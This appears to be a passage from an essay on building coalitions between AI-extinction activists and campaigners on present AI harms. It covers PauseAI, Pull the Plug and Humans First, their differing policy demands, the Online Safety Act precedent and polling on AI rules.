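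McCoy calls jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres "symptoms" of an underlying problem, a group of billionaires whom nobody can hold to account. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* likewise proposes concentrated power as the common ground between people who fear extinction and people with other fears. Some groups have already tried working together. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group says that it and Pull the Plug, which campaigns on AI's existing harms, were equally represented at the London march in February 2026. According to Transformer, the marchers included a computing graduate who feared extinction and illustrators who objected to AI companies copying their work.

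Resistance to such alliances comes from both camps. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem would overwhelm the campaign, citing arguments about data centres' water use as an example. Chen, in *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, urges people who care about AI's present harms not to work under the "AI safety" banner. He fears it will create a bureaucracy of audits and evaluations that leaves companies free to keep collecting people's data. The digital rights group Fight for the Future takes a middle position in *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), published in the week that company heads began calling for a slower pace.

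The bigger problem is that these groups want different things from governments. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with binding powers. Humans First, which is led by conservatives, has an "America First" platform that includes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). PauseAI wants an international halt, which would need China's agreement, and tighter export controls are unlikely to help secure it. People fighting a data centre can get everything they asked for while the company trains its next model elsewhere. Forsberg's coalition was better placed because pacifists and retired admirals could support the same halt despite disagreeing about almost everything else.

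A campaign that starts with a narrower harm can still lead to broad rules. A coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager. Her father's campaign helped to produce the Online Safety Act, which gave a regulator powers that ministers have since extended, including to AI chatbots. Parliament could do this without another country's agreement, but a limit on frontier AI would probably not last if only one country kept to it.

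PauseAI's American branch comes closest to Forsberg's approach. Felix De Simone, its organising director, told Transformer that it welcomes people with any concern about AI who agree with its proposed solutions. A mutual, inspected halt to training more powerful models might also appeal to opponents of data centres, since companies would need fewer new ones, though they would still need many to run existing models. But Forsberg had an advantage that wording can't create, because most Americans already liked the idea of a freeze before her campaign became well known. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of respondents wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development, which is a much milder demand than a halt.
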